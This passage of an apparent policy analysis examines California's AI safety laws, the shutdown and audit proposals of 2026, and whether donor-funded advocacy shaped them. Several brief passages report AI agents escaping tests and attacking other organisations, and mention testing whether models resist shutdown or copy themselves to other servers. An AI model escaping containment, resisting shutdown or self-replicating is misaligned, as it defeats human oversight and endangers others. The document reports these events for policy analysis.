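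One proposal for the experts to consider was to place verifiers in frontier developers' offices. An auditor who visits once a year mostly sees records of past events, whereas someone working on site might notice a test going wrong. This difference had mattered more since July, when OpenAI learned from Hugging Face that its own agents had escaped from a test.

Newsom also asked how outsiders could verify the safety frameworks that SB 53 requires, and whether developers should have to report more kinds of cases where they lose control of a model. The last subject was a "kill switch", a government-verified way to shut down a frontier model. The order did not yet require one, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*.

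The 2026 incidents are the best explanation for this order. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, attributed Newsom's "change of tune" to growing public alarm after agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of tests and attacked other organisations. Newsom wanted to extend the reporting rule that had failed to cover those attacks. A week before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development, and several other industry leaders endorsed the idea. That made it harder for opponents to claim that only outsiders wanted stronger rules. But Amodei's call also followed the incidents, so company support was probably not a separate cause.

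### The November recommendations

The Government Operations Agency's 85-page report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which Newsom released on 18 November, went well beyond SB 53. Its expert advisers included Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, and Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who studies AI regulation. The comparison below draws mainly on the list in CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

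| Subject | SB 1047 | November 2026 recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Each developer writes its own protocol | The state sets minimum standards |
| Audits | Once a year, by an auditor the developer hires | Throughout training and use, by licensed auditors whom the state might assign |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut models down | Developers must demonstrate that they can, and the state may order it |
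| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 48 hours |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and some advisers | Contractors and former employees added to SB 53's protections |
| Use of AI to design AI | No specific limit | Disclosure of the computing used, and a state power to impose limits |

Under both SB 1047 and the new California laws, a developer can choose and pay its own auditor, a conflict of interest that the idea of assigning auditors is meant to address. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies. Auditors want the companies to keep working with them. State officials could remove some of that pressure by choosing the auditor, but they would need enough expertise to choose well.

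The report also proposed money for CalCompute, which neither bill funded. A surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay auditors would finance it.

The Governor of California's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), promised minimum standards for "all AI developers". But UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report by the Anadolu news agency, described them as rules for major developers of advanced models. Any bill would have to settle which developers the standards cover. Applying the full testing system to every small company would revive the objection about startups that helped defeat SB 1047.

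### How a state shutdown would work

Under SB 1047, a company would have decided when to shut its model down, and the Attorney General could have asked a court to intervene. According to UA.News, the November report would let state officials order a shutdown if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of the model. The order would take effect at once, and the developer could then ask a court to suspend it.

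The developer would still be responsible for containing a fault as soon as it found one. The state would step in only if the developer could not or would not act, according to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, an Arabic account of the report. Developers would prepare with their cloud providers to stop training, disable agents and restrict access. Independent testers would regularly check that a model could not resist shutdown or copy itself to other servers.

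A mistaken order could cut off a service that hospitals or businesses rely on. To limit that danger, the report proposes requiring officials to use the least restrictive measure that would work and to lift the order once the threat has passed. The Office of Emergency Services would have to investigate after every order.

The power would be much less useful once a model was running on computers its developer did not control. Al Bayan says the report acknowledges this. The same difficulty led Wiener to limit SB 1047's shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled.

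### From recommendations to bills

None of these recommendations is binding. Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* reports that on 23 November Newsom said his administration had drafted legislation and wanted it passed within 30 days. KALW's *Newsom lays out some goals for last six weeks in office* (2026) quotes him predicting that his successor would otherwise need another five or six months.

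The legislative calendar made a quick vote unlikely. All pending bills died when the two-year session ended on 30 November, and the new legislature was due to meet for about two hours on 7 December before going into recess until 4 January, legislative expert Chris Micheli explained in KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra also takes office on 4 January.

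Newsom said on 1 December that four lawmakers, whom he did not name, had drafted bills based on the report, and that he would issue another order to help agencies prepare for the bills. CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026) identified two relevant proposals, one by Senator Josh Becker to slow, or "pace", AI development and one by McNerney for safety standards and mandatory evaluations. If the legislature passed them in a special session, they could take effect immediately. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would normally not take effect until January 2028.

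Becerra has promised to move quickly on standards, independent verification, incident reporting and "real shutdown authority". His support matters more than Newsom's draft because he will probably be the one to sign or veto any resulting bill.

Anthropic's position had also changed considerably since July 2024, when it asked Wiener to scale back the policing of companies before any harm occurred. On 30 November Amodei published an outline for legislation that included risk assessments before training, evaluators inside companies and government power to block unsafe models. This blocking power resembles SB 1047's ban on risky releases, except that a public authority would decide in advance. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reported that critics still thought the plan too weak to stop the most dangerous advances.

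### Why liability has not returned

Neither the CalMatters list of recommendations nor Becerra's promises include new liability for catastrophic harm. The RAISE Act gives victims no new right to sue, and SB 813 is more likely to help a developer defend itself than to help anyone claim damages.

Mehta Stein and Harris argued in *California Governor's Report Sidesteps AI Liability* (2025) that Newsom's first expert group, by leaving liability out of its June 2025 report, had stalled new liability bills until at least 2026 and suggested to legislators that he would veto them. They were right about the delay, but their comparison with the delaying tactics of tobacco companies goes too far, because the group's report led fairly directly to SB 53.

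Newsom accepted a right to sue when chatbots harm children, so he did not oppose all AI liability. The harm in those cases is easier to imagine and usually involves one family and one product. A claim after a cyberattack or a biological attack could ruin a developer, so developers would have much more reason to fight a law that allowed such claims.

### The federal threat to state laws

On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that conflicted with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. It directed the Department of Justice to challenge such laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states. The department announced an AI Litigation Task Force on 9 January 2026. Newsom's office responded to the order in *Trump’s AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation* (2025), saying that Trump was trying to override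 laws that protect the public.

An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the task force has to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or with federal law. Lawyers discussing the RAISE Act have suggested that opponents might call its disclosure rules compelled speech, or argue that differing state rules burden trade between states. Opponents might also claim that federal AI policy displaces the law, but that argument is harder to make while Congress has passed no comparable statute.

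States kept legislating despite the threat. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump's order, and the Illinois and California laws followed in 2026. The threat could still matter more for future laws. A company has a stronger interstate commerce argument against a state that orders it to shut down a model used across the country than against one that asks it to publish a document.

Federal policy has meanwhile left large gaps in AI regulation. Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licences for new models, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found that the federal centre that tests AI models receives $10 million a year, had no permanent leader in November 2026 and had stopped publishing its research. This weakens the case for leaving frontier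 safety to the federal government, at least for now.

The November 2026 elections made Congress less likely to simply override state AI laws. Democrats won at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. They could probably find the 60 Senate votes needed to bring some AI safety bill to a vote, but overriding a presidential veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. A compromise might combine federal safety rules with limits on state laws. Wiener, who will join the new House, wants a federal regulator, compulsory audits and an emergency stop, but Entrevue's *A New Face in US Congress to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* reports that he opposes any broad federal law preventing states from making their own rules.

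## What the advocacy spending achieved

Donors paid groups to campaign for an AI safety law, and California now has one, but this does not show that the money produced the law. Wiener might have passed something similar without the donors, or their first campaign might even have delayed it. Judging the effect of the spending requires knowing what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe.

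In *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy*, a 2011 article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt explained why evaluating results is especially hard in politics. A food bank can count the meals it serves, but an advocacy campaign may show no progress for years and then succeed suddenly. Its opponents adapt to its tactics, many groups work on the same issue, and each has a reason to exaggerate its own part. The article compares the large American campaign for health care reform, which passed in 2010, with the one for a bill to limit carbon emissions, which never reached the Senate floor. Both campaigns had spent heavily and prepared for years, and Teles and Schmitt thought the difference in outcome might have been mainly "dumb luck".

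### From a grant to a company's conduct

The grants could have made AI companies safer only by funding capable organisations that influenced a bill, helped it through the legislature and got it signed. Companies then had to change their behaviour because of the law.

| Link | Evidence that it depended on the sponsors | Evidence that it did not | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant to organisation | Two donors supplied much of the known funding of the Center for AI Safety and its Action Fund | No recorded grant from them to Economic Security California Action | High for the Action Fund, unclear for the others |
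| Organisation to bill text | CalCompute came from a sponsor's parent organisation | Industry, committees and the Working Group reshaped both bills | Moderate for SB 1047, lower for SB 53 |
| Bill text to votes | Sponsors recruited unions, researchers and actors | Wiener's standing, large Democratic majorities, and perhaps an expected veto | Low to moderate |
| Votes to signature | The sponsors' first bill led to the Working Group | Newsom rejected that bill despite their campaign | Low directly, higher indirectly |
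| Signature to company conduct | Companies must now follow their published plans | Leading companies already had such plans | Little evidence so far |

Political scientists often study single cases by process tracing, which means checking a causal claim against the evidence it predicts. The claim that the donors' money mattered fails if the grants arrived too late to help the campaign, or if others would have done all the sponsors' work without them. The claim gains support from evidence that would be surprising unless the sponsors mattered, such as a clause that only a sponsor had wanted, or a legislator who changed position after meeting one.

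Open Philanthropy made its last grant to the Center for AI Safety four months before Wiener introduced SB 1047, and the Action Fund was already registered to lobby. This timing is consistent with the campaign having had an effect, but it is weak evidence because the dates would be the same if the campaign had made no difference.

CalCompute is the clearest sign that a sponsor influenced SB 1047. It had little to do with catastrophic risk, and its place in the bill is hard to explain without Economic Security California Action. But the known grants from Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn went to other organisations, so CalCompute is not evidence that the AI safety donors' money influenced the bill.

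Correspondence between the sponsors and Wiener's office could settle who wrote the safety provisions. San Francisco Public Press reported that the Senate Rules Committee withheld such records for SB 53 under a legal exemption that allowed but did not require it to do so.

The votes on SB 1047 are harder to interpret. More than 150 organisations and individuals opposed the bill, outnumbering its supporters by more than three to one, according to Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California*. The legislature passed it anyway, which could mean the sponsors helped legislators resist the pressure.

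Two other technology bills from 2024 show that passage was not guaranteed. Assemblymember Josh Lowenthal's bill to fine social media companies for harming children won unanimous votes until it reached the Senate Appropriations Committee, where amendments close to Meta's recommendations weakened it so much that he shelved it. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan shelved her bill on AI discrimination after the Senate drastically narrowed it. But Lowenthal's bill also had well-organised support, from the established advocacy group Common Sense Media, so the sponsors' presence cannot by itself explain why SB 1047 survived.

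### What research on lobbying predicts

Studies of many campaigns can show how often money makes a difference, though not whether it did in a particular case. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2008), one of the largest such studies, followed 98 issues in Washington for four years. To avoid choosing only famous fights, the researchers sampled organisations from federal lobbying reports, giving more weight to the most active, and asked a lobbyist at each one what he or she had worked on most recently. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002. They grouped everyone who wanted the same result on an issue into a "side", and found 214 sides.

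After four years, policy had not changed on 58 of the 98 issues, had changed modestly on 13, and had changed significantly on 27. Having more money was a poor predictor of winning. The side that spent more on lobbying got its way on 52% of the issues where the researchers could make the comparison, and the side with larger campaign contributions did so on 47%. In their 2009 synopsis of the book, Baumgartner and colleagues concluded that resources explain less than 5% of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts.

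Money may still matter. Legal spending may barely predict who wins an important lawsuit, because both sides usually hire good lawyers, but a party with no lawyer would probably do badly. Lobbying is similar, because a strong campaign for change provokes a strong defence. Only 19 of the 98 issues had a large imbalance in resources. Rich and poor groups also often joined the same side, which weakened the link between any one group's wealth and its success. Existing policy already reflects earlier lobbying, so a wealthy group may only need to preserve it.

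A Cato Institute review of the book observed that money does not bring victory but does assure a place in the game, which is probably the best description of what the AI safety grants bought. In 2022 hardly anyone in Sacramento was working full time on catastrophic risk from AI. Two years later, several organisations could draft amendments, find witnesses and answer the industry's lawyers.

The study did find that having more resources than the opposing side helped somewhat, after controlling for other factors. For a side seeking change, moving from the bottom fifth of the range of relative resources to the top fifth raised the estimated chance of at least modest success within two years from 17% to 32%. After four years the advantage had disappeared. For a side defending existing policy, the same move raised the two-year chance from 76% to 94%.

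The executive branch mattered more. Advocates of change had an estimated 24% chance of success within two years when the president's administration was not defending existing policy, and a 6% chance when it was. The administration defended existing policy on 18 issues, and policy changed significantly on only one of them within two years. The administration wanted change on 12 issues, and policy changed significantly on seven of them.

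SB 1047 and SB 53 fit this pattern. Governor Newsom opposed SB 1047, which failed, and his administration helped refine SB 53, which passed. Someone who knew his position could have predicted both results without knowing what anyone had spent. But the pattern doesn't show whether the sponsors helped change his position.

A study of Washington a generation ago applies only partly to Sacramento. Democrats controlled both houses of California's legislature, which made deadlock less likely, and frontier AI was new to legislators, while most of the 98 issues in the study had long histories.

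Another well-known study, by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, seems to contradict this one. It compared the positions of leading interest groups and industries with what government did on a wide range of policy questions from opinion polls. The Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) reports that these positions predicted outcomes much better than public opinion did. Both results can be true, because the richer side can lose many individual fights while policy as a whole stays close to what established groups want. Gilens and Page's finding suggests that SB 1047's opponents had the advantage, because the established industry was on their side, even though the bill did well in polls.

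### If there had been no SB 1047

SB 1047 gave Newsom the occasion to announce the Working Group, which he did along with his veto of the bill. In a July 2025 speech, published as Capitol Weekly's *Senator Scott Wiener* (2025), Wiener stressed that the governor "didn't just veto it" but also made clear that the state needed to do something.

Wiener planned SB 53 around the Working Group from the start. Early in 2025 he told KQED that he could not wait until the summer to introduce a bill, but might add some or all of the group's recommendations once it had made them. In the meantime he used CalCompute and the whistleblower protections, which he called the "least controversial" pieces of SB 1047 in an October 2025 podcast interview (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, *Scaling Laws*, 2025). The path from SB 1047 through the veto and the Working Group to SB 53 is therefore well documented, and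 the evidence doesn't come only from people who wanted credit for it.

California might have passed a transparency law even without SB 1047. By 2025 the companies were publishing more worrying test results, and Anthropic had proposed a transparency law of its own. Newsom might have asked experts for advice anyway. New York's bill is a poor comparison because legislators there began work after the fight in California and borrowed heavily from SB 1047. A similar California law would probably have come later, perhaps after the Hugging Face attack in July 2026, and it might then have been stricter.

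### If Wiener had proposed SB 53 first

A bill like SB 53, introduced in 2024, might have become law a year earlier and avoided the fight over SB 1047. Astral Codex Ten quotes a similar proposal that Dean Ball, who opposed SB 1047, made after the veto. He suggested splitting the bill into smaller pieces and working separately on audits, whistleblower protections and transparency, and he expected a serious effort on any of these to produce "something sensible". The blog replied that Wiener had already weakened SB 1047 substantially without winning over its main opponents, and that Ball needed to show that any of them would accept a slightly weaker bill.

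Newsom signed a law on whistleblowers and transparency within a year, which supports Ball's position on both. But it does not show that the same bill would have passed in 2024. SB 53 had the support of a report by the governor's own experts, whose leaders included one of SB 1047's best-known critics. Anthropic justified its endorsement partly by contrasting SB 53 with the previous year's proposals, so the failed bill made the new one look moderate. If SB 53 had come first, opponents might have treated its requirement to publish a safety plan as extreme.

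Some evidence also suggests that a modest bill could have passed quietly. Wiener said in the *Scaling Laws* interview that he texted his 2023 outline to investors and senior technology people, including some he expected to dislike it, and heard almost nothing back. He also sent a draft of SB 1047 to future opponents, some of whom thought it looked reasonable. The bill drew very little discussion for about three months after he introduced it, until several large social media accounts attacked it. A narrower bill might have attracted even less attention, but Wiener had expected SB 1047 to be "a typical tech regulation bill", so his sense of what would provoke a fight was unreliable.

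### If nobody had funded the sponsors

Wiener's account suggests that he would have taken up AI safety without the sponsors. He said that people at AI companies and some startup founders had asked him to discuss the subject and invited him to dinners and salons. In August 2024, he said in Frazier, Wiener and Patja's *State Senator Scott Wiener on His Controversial AI Bill, SB 1047* (2024) that he had been working on the bill for a year and a half. By that account, he began in early 2023, before the Action Fund appeared on the federal lobbying register.

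His account is useful but not neutral. A senator would rather say that AI engineers persuaded him than that donors did. His memory is also imperfect. He recalled nearly 80% support in polls that included one designed with opponents, but Astral Codex Ten reported 62% for that poll. AI safety donors may also have paid for the jobs or training of some people he met at the salons, so his meetings may not have been independent of philanthropy even if no sponsor arranged them.

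Without the grants, Wiener would probably still have introduced an AI safety bill, but it would have been less detailed and had a smaller coalition. He had experience of technology law, including California's 2018 net neutrality law, and his office did much of the negotiating itself. Economic Security California Action might still have brought him CalCompute. But his staff, who also handled housing, transport and other subjects, could have done only some of the work of turning a worry about catastrophic risk into workable duties, recruiting expert witnesses and responding quickly to amendments. The grants therefore seem to have mattered most to the quality of SB 1047's text and to how far the bill got.

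The advocacy spending affected SB 53 mostly indirectly. Sponsors helped get SB 1047 to Newsom's desk, his veto led to the Working Group, and the group's report shaped SB 53. If SB 1047 had died in committee, Newsom would have had less reason to convene the group. Getting the bill to his desk may therefore have been the sponsors' most important contribution, even though it didn't become law as they had intended.

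### Whether SB 1047 was a costly failure

Supporters worked on SB 1047 for most of a year, but it did not become law. The bill also led the industry to watch Sacramento. Teles and Schmitt warn that early successes can mobilise the opposition and make later change harder, and something like that happened here. The fight over SB 1047 helped show investors why state politics mattered, and the technology industry's new election committees of 2025 had far more money than any AI safety sponsor. Wiener found the experience "exceptionally painful" and said he lost supporters over it. Advocates had used up some of his goodwill on a bill that failed.

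Supporters of SB 1047 point first to the Working Group, but they claim other benefits too. After the veto, Wiener said in a statement on the California State Senate website that the debate had "dramatically advanced" AI safety internationally. Astral Codex Ten argued that the campaign had put both sides' predictions about AI on record and had shown left-wing critics that the AI safety movement would oppose large technology companies, which many had doubted. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action called 2024 "a huge learning year for everyone" while the bill was still awaiting Newsom's decision.

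These claims deserve some suspicion, because people who have just lost usually find something to praise in the effort. Teles and Schmitt do offer a precedent in the Equal Rights Amendment, which failed but still led to change through the courts. But the carbon bill they discuss supports the opposite view. It failed after more than a decade of work, and they feared its defeat would delay action for years. A failed campaign can help a later one succeed or exhaust its supporters, and nobody can tell which until afterwards.

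On balance, SB 1047 probably helped SB 53 more than it hurt it. The Working Group is evidence that it helped, and nobody has shown that the fight over SB 1047 lost SB 53 a particular vote or provision. This does not make SB 1047 a good plan for passing a transparency law, because the benefit depended on Newsom choosing to appoint experts as well as veto the bill, and no donor could have counted on that in 2023.

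### A break-even calculation

A campaign can be worth funding even if it will probably fail. If it costs C and success is worth V, its expected benefit is V multiplied by how much it raises the chance of success. The campaign is worth funding if that increase is greater than C divided by V.

The value of an AI safety law depends on how much it reduces the risk of a disaster. Suppose a disaster would cost $100 billion. A law would be worth $10 million if it cut the probability of that disaster by one in 10,000, $100 million if it cut it by one in 1,000, and $1 billion if it cut it by one in 100. The table shows how many percentage points a $3 million campaign would have to add to the law's chance of passing to be worth its cost. All the inputs are invented, though $3 million is a little more than the roughly $2.4 million in known grants to the Action Fund.

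| Cost of campaign | Law worth $10 million | Law worth $100 million | Law worth $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 10 points | 1 point | 0.1 points |
| $3 million | 30 points | 3 points | 0.3 points |
| $10 million | 100 points | 10 points | 1 point |

Even an expensive campaign with a small effect would pay for itself if the law were worth $1 billion. If the law were worth $10 million, a $3 million campaign would need to raise its chance of passing by 30 percentage points to break even. That is about twice the 15-point increase that Baumgartner and colleagues estimated for advocates of change who moved from low to high resources. A $3 million campaign that adds 15 points breaks even if the law is worth $20 million, while one that adds a single point breaks even only if the law is worth $300 million.

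The answer therefore depends mostly on the value of the law. Better records might narrow the estimate of the campaign's cost to within a factor of two or three, but informed people could disagree a hundredfold or more about how much a published safety plan reduces the risk of catastrophe. Wiener said in February 2026 that it was too soon to judge whether SB 53 was effective, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Any estimate of the law's value also has to account for what companies spend on compliance and the chance that Congress overrides the law. If a law does more harm than good, campaigning for it isn't worthwhile at any cost.

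Donors should judge the SB 1047 campaign by its prospects when they funded it, as well as by the veto. Astral Codex Ten reported that prediction markets gave the bill a 33% chance of becoming law the day before Newsom vetoed it. If that chance would have been 23% without the sponsors, and the bill was worth $100 million, their work had an expected value of $10 million that day, even though the veto soon reduced its value for passing SB 1047 to zero.

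The calculation changes again if SB 1047 helped SB 53 pass. If SB 53 is worth $50 million, a $3 million campaign for SB 1047 would have paid for itself by raising SB 53's chance of passing by more than six percentage points. People who think the Working Group was essential will find an increase that large easy to believe, but those who think SB 53 merely wrote down what companies already did will doubt that it is worth $50 million.

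### Advocacy or research

Breaking even is too low a standard for a donor with other good options. A $3 million campaign for a law worth $100 million would break even if it raised the chance of enactment by three percentage points. If the donor could instead fund a $3 million research programme that would produce $15 million of value, the campaign would have to raise that chance by more than 15 points to be the better choice.

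Astral Codex Ten defends advocacy by arguing that the earlier people get involved, the more it matters to shape coalitions and expectations, though it accepts that direct work on a problem can be useful early on. Other advocates say that much academic research on AI policy is too abstract to influence legislators, and that the industry can spend far more on lobbying than safety groups. Sceptics reply that counting corporate lobbyists exaggerates the imbalance, because most of them work on many subjects and few know much about frontier models. If so, training people who already understand AI safety to work in politics may be a better use of money than hiring more ordinary lobbyists.

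Advocacy also carries a reputational risk that research mostly avoids. Ball feared that the AI safety movement would respond to the veto by allying with unions and other critics of technology, and become "just another generic left-wing cause". It could then lose the trust of engineers and companies, whose cooperation safety research often needs. The blog was more favorable to such alliances, since coalition partners do not have to agree on everything. SB 53 later drew support from both Anthropic and several unions, so the choice between companies and unions was less stark than Ball had feared, at least for a transparency law.

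The spending on research and the spending on advocacy helped each other. The Working Group relied on evidence from model testing, and legislative staff cited experiments on deception and biological risk. Without that research, the sponsors would have had much less evidence to present at hearings. But they still needed advocates to draft a bill and to answer an objection from CalChamber the week before a vote.

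Teles and Schmitt observe that foundations often hesitate to fund advocacy because they fear looking political and because the results are hard to assess. They advise donors to fund many efforts, judge them together over a long period, and pay more attention to the quality of organisations than to single campaigns. By that standard, it counts in the sponsors' favour that they kept going after the veto, adapted their demands and worked with former critics.

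This advice makes failure hard to recognise, because a donor can always say that a campaign needs more time or that a lost bill built useful relationships. Teles and Schmitt want expert evaluators who are close to the campaigns, but in a field as small as AI safety, those evaluators often know the people they are assessing and share their hopes. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Assessing Advocacy* offers a partial remedy. It lists nine conditions for comparing possible campaigns, including effective champions and good timing, to use alongside expert judgement. In early 2024, SB 1047 would have scored well on its champion. A donor who wrote down such scores before making a grant, with an estimate of the governor's likely response, could at least compare them with the result.

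## What the two bills show about which demands can be won

Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have imposed safety duties and liability on AI companies, and signed SB 53, which asks them for openness. That difference may explain his decisions, but SB 53 also followed a report by his own experts, had a frontier developer's endorsement and arrived a year later, when the evidence of risk was stronger. Two bills are too few to tell which of these differences mattered. Other AI bills can help, because some of them had one of SB 53's advantages without the rest.

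### Two other vetoes and what followed

The closest parallel to SB 1047 and SB 53 is a pair of bills about software that helps employers make decisions about workers. In 2025 Senator Jerry McNerney wrote SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which the California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored. The bill would have applied to nearly every employment decision, including hiring and promotion, and protected contractors as well as employees. Employers would have had to tell workers about the software before using it and again after some decisions. SB 7 passed the Senate 28–9 and the Assembly 45–17, according to a floor analysis by the California Legislature (2025).

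Newsom vetoed SB 7 on 13 October 2025, two weeks after he signed SB 53. HR Dive quoted his complaint that the vetoed bill imposed "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools". He also thought it duplicated existing regulation, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips' *California Governor Vetoes No Robo Bosses Act*.

On 30 September 2026 he signed SB 947, which had the same nickname and the same sponsor. It covers only discipline and dismissal. An employer may not rely solely on software for these decisions. If it relies mainly on software, a person must check the result against the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel records, and the employer must then tell the employee that it used the software. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026) lists what the new law left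 out: hiring, promotion, contractors and the advance notices.

Legislation on chatbots for children followed a similar course. In 2025 Newsom signed SB 243, which requires companies to tell users that a companion chatbot is not a person and to have a procedure for responding to talk of suicide. Legislators had weakened the bill before it reached him. *What Tech Bills California Governor Newsom Signed Or Vetoed in 2025* (Mithani, 2025) reported that two prominent child safety groups withdrew their support and backed a stronger bill, AB 1064. That bill would have barred companies from offering chatbots to minors unless they could ensure that the chatbots would not encourage self-harm or hold sexual conversations. Newsom vetoed AB 1064 hours after signing SB 243, according to the Associated Press' *California Governor Signs Laws Aimed at Protecting Kids From Social Media* (2026).

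Eleven months later he signed SB 1119, which requires child safety audits of companion chatbots and lets injured children sue. It replaced SB 243's rules on minors with much more extensive ones. National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* (2026) describes risk assessments before release and default settings that limit a child to two hours a day.

### Weaker duties and no new liability

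In 2025 Newsom vetoed several bills that only required companies to disclose something, which counts against the idea that SB 53 passed because its duties were light. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) lists one that would have made health insurers report how many claims they denied after using AI, and another that would have made data centres estimate their water use. He also vetoed SB 7, which relied heavily on notices. Its sanctions were mild, with a penalty of $500 per violation and no right for workers to sue, according to the law firm Duane Morris' *Robo Boss Rejection* (2025).

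Newsom has also signed bills that add liability. In 2025 he signed AB 316, which stops a company from defending itself in court by arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously, and AB 621, which lets people sue over sexual deepfakes of themselves. In 2026 he signed SB 1119 and AB 1883, which bans certain kinds of AI surveillance at work. Workers can enforce that ban in court, according to National Law Review's *California Governor Signs Array of Employment Bills, Vetoes Menopause Protected Category Bill* (2026). These laws let identifiable people sue over fairly familiar injuries. None of them exposes a frontier developer to damages for a mass-casualty event. Newsom may well object to that kind of liability in particular, but SB 1047 is the only one of these bills that tested this.

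A bill's breadth predicts Governor Newsom's decisions somewhat better than its severity does. He complained that SB 1047 regulated "even the most basic functions", and he made nearly the same complaint about SB 7 a year later. According to a summary by the law firm WilmerHale on Mondaq, in 2026 he vetoed a bill on AI in psychotherapy partly because its definitions were imprecise, and one on the sale of personal data partly because the budget did not cover its cost. But a governor can call almost any bill too broad, so the complaint is weak evidence of his motive.

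Governor Newsom's stated reasons for vetoing SB 1047 in 2024 poorly predicted his later decisions. He had faulted the bill for ignoring whether a system "involves critical decision-making". Yet he later vetoed SB 7, which concerned hiring and firing decisions, and signed SB 53, which ignores the setting in which a model is used, much like SB 1047.

### The governor's expert panel

SB 53 had the support of a report that Newsom had commissioned from a panel. Newsom (2025), in *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, called the report "a roadmap" and said the bill built on it. Such a panel is probably not necessary to win his signature, because he also signed SB 947 and SB 1119, two significant AI laws that do not appear to have had a comparable panel behind them.

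The panel also explains why SB 53 exists better than it explains what the law contains, since the law omits the independent assessment that the panel's members wanted. The report clearly gave Newsom a way to sign a frontier AI bill without seeming to reverse himself, because he had said in 2024 that he wanted evidence first.

Direct negotiation may have mattered as much as the report. Wiener thanked the administration for helping to refine SB 53, and Mithani notes that Newsom's office also took part in discussions on SB 243. Newsom signed both bills. Crediting negotiation is close to saying that he signs bills he has already agreed to, but advocates can still act on it by finding out before the final vote what his staff would accept.

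### A divided industry and existing practice

Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 made it harder for opponents to claim that the whole industry objected, but the industry was not united against SB 1047 in 2024 either. Elon Musk supported that bill, and Anthropic thought its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, although West Hawaii Today reported that the company found parts of it "concerning or ambiguous". Anthropic's firmer support in 2025 may also have resulted from SB 53's lighter duties, in which case it wasn't a separate cause of the bill's passage.

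The workplace bills show that a governor can sign a bill despite organised business opposition. CalChamber (2025) credited the veto of SB 7 to "a broad, diverse coalition". CalChamber also led the opposition to SB 947, but that effort failed.

Assembly votes may measure the breadth of opposition better than endorsements do. SB 1047 received 48 votes there and SB 7 received 45, while SB 53 received 59. An override needs 54, so only SB 53 passed the Assembly with enough votes to override a veto. Since the legislature almost never overrides a governor, the counts probably matter more as a sign of how many members business groups had persuaded than as a threat to override.

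A related explanation is that SB 53 required things the leading companies already did. Anthropic wrote in its letter of support that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had similar safety policies (printed in California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). Companies that sold models in Europe also faced the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The EU's voluntary code of practice sets out how developers can comply. A developer covered by SB 53 that also sold its models in Europe would therefore have had to prepare much of the same material anyway.

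If demands succeed because they match what companies already do, new obligations should fail. That fits the removal of audits from SB 53 and New York's removal of its ban on risky releases. It does not fit Illinois, which required frontier developers to hire auditors, or SB 1119, whose duties went well beyond what chatbot companies were doing. Matching existing practice probably made SB 53 easy to accept, but legislators elsewhere were able to go further.

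### Federal inaction and evidence of risk

The lack of federal rules cannot by itself explain why Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but signed SB 53. He cited it as a reason to sign SB 53, but Congress had not acted in 2024 either, as he acknowledged in his SB 1047 veto message. According to the same message, he had signed more than a dozen AI bills on specific risks in the 30 days before the veto.

In 2024 Newsom could point to national guidance that the US AI Safety Institute was preparing, but a year later Congress had come close to suspending state AI laws without replacing them. He has since mentioned the lack of federal rules when signing other bills, including SB 947, according to TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026). But he vetoed SB 7 despite the same lack of rules, so it seems to be more a justification for signing bills he already supports than a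 reason he supports them.

Stronger evidence of risk can help explain why legislators wanted some law, but not why they settled for SB 53. Such evidence should lead to stronger laws, yet SB 53 demanded less than SB 1047 even though companies' own tests had become more worrying. Wiener then weakened the bill further between July and September 2025, although nothing had made the risks look smaller.

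Evidence of harm did not save SB 7 either. According to BenefitsPRO (2025), McNerney had cited more than 550 products for monitoring workers and said that some systems had led employers to fire people by mistake. In the chatbot dispute, a California teenager's death inspired part of the 2026 legislation, but families were already reporting such deaths when Newsom vetoed AB 1064. By September 2026, Meta had agreed to pay many billions of dollars to settle states' claims that it had designed its products to addict children. The settlement and the trials that year may have changed the politics more than any new finding about chatbots.

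### The stronger bill that came first

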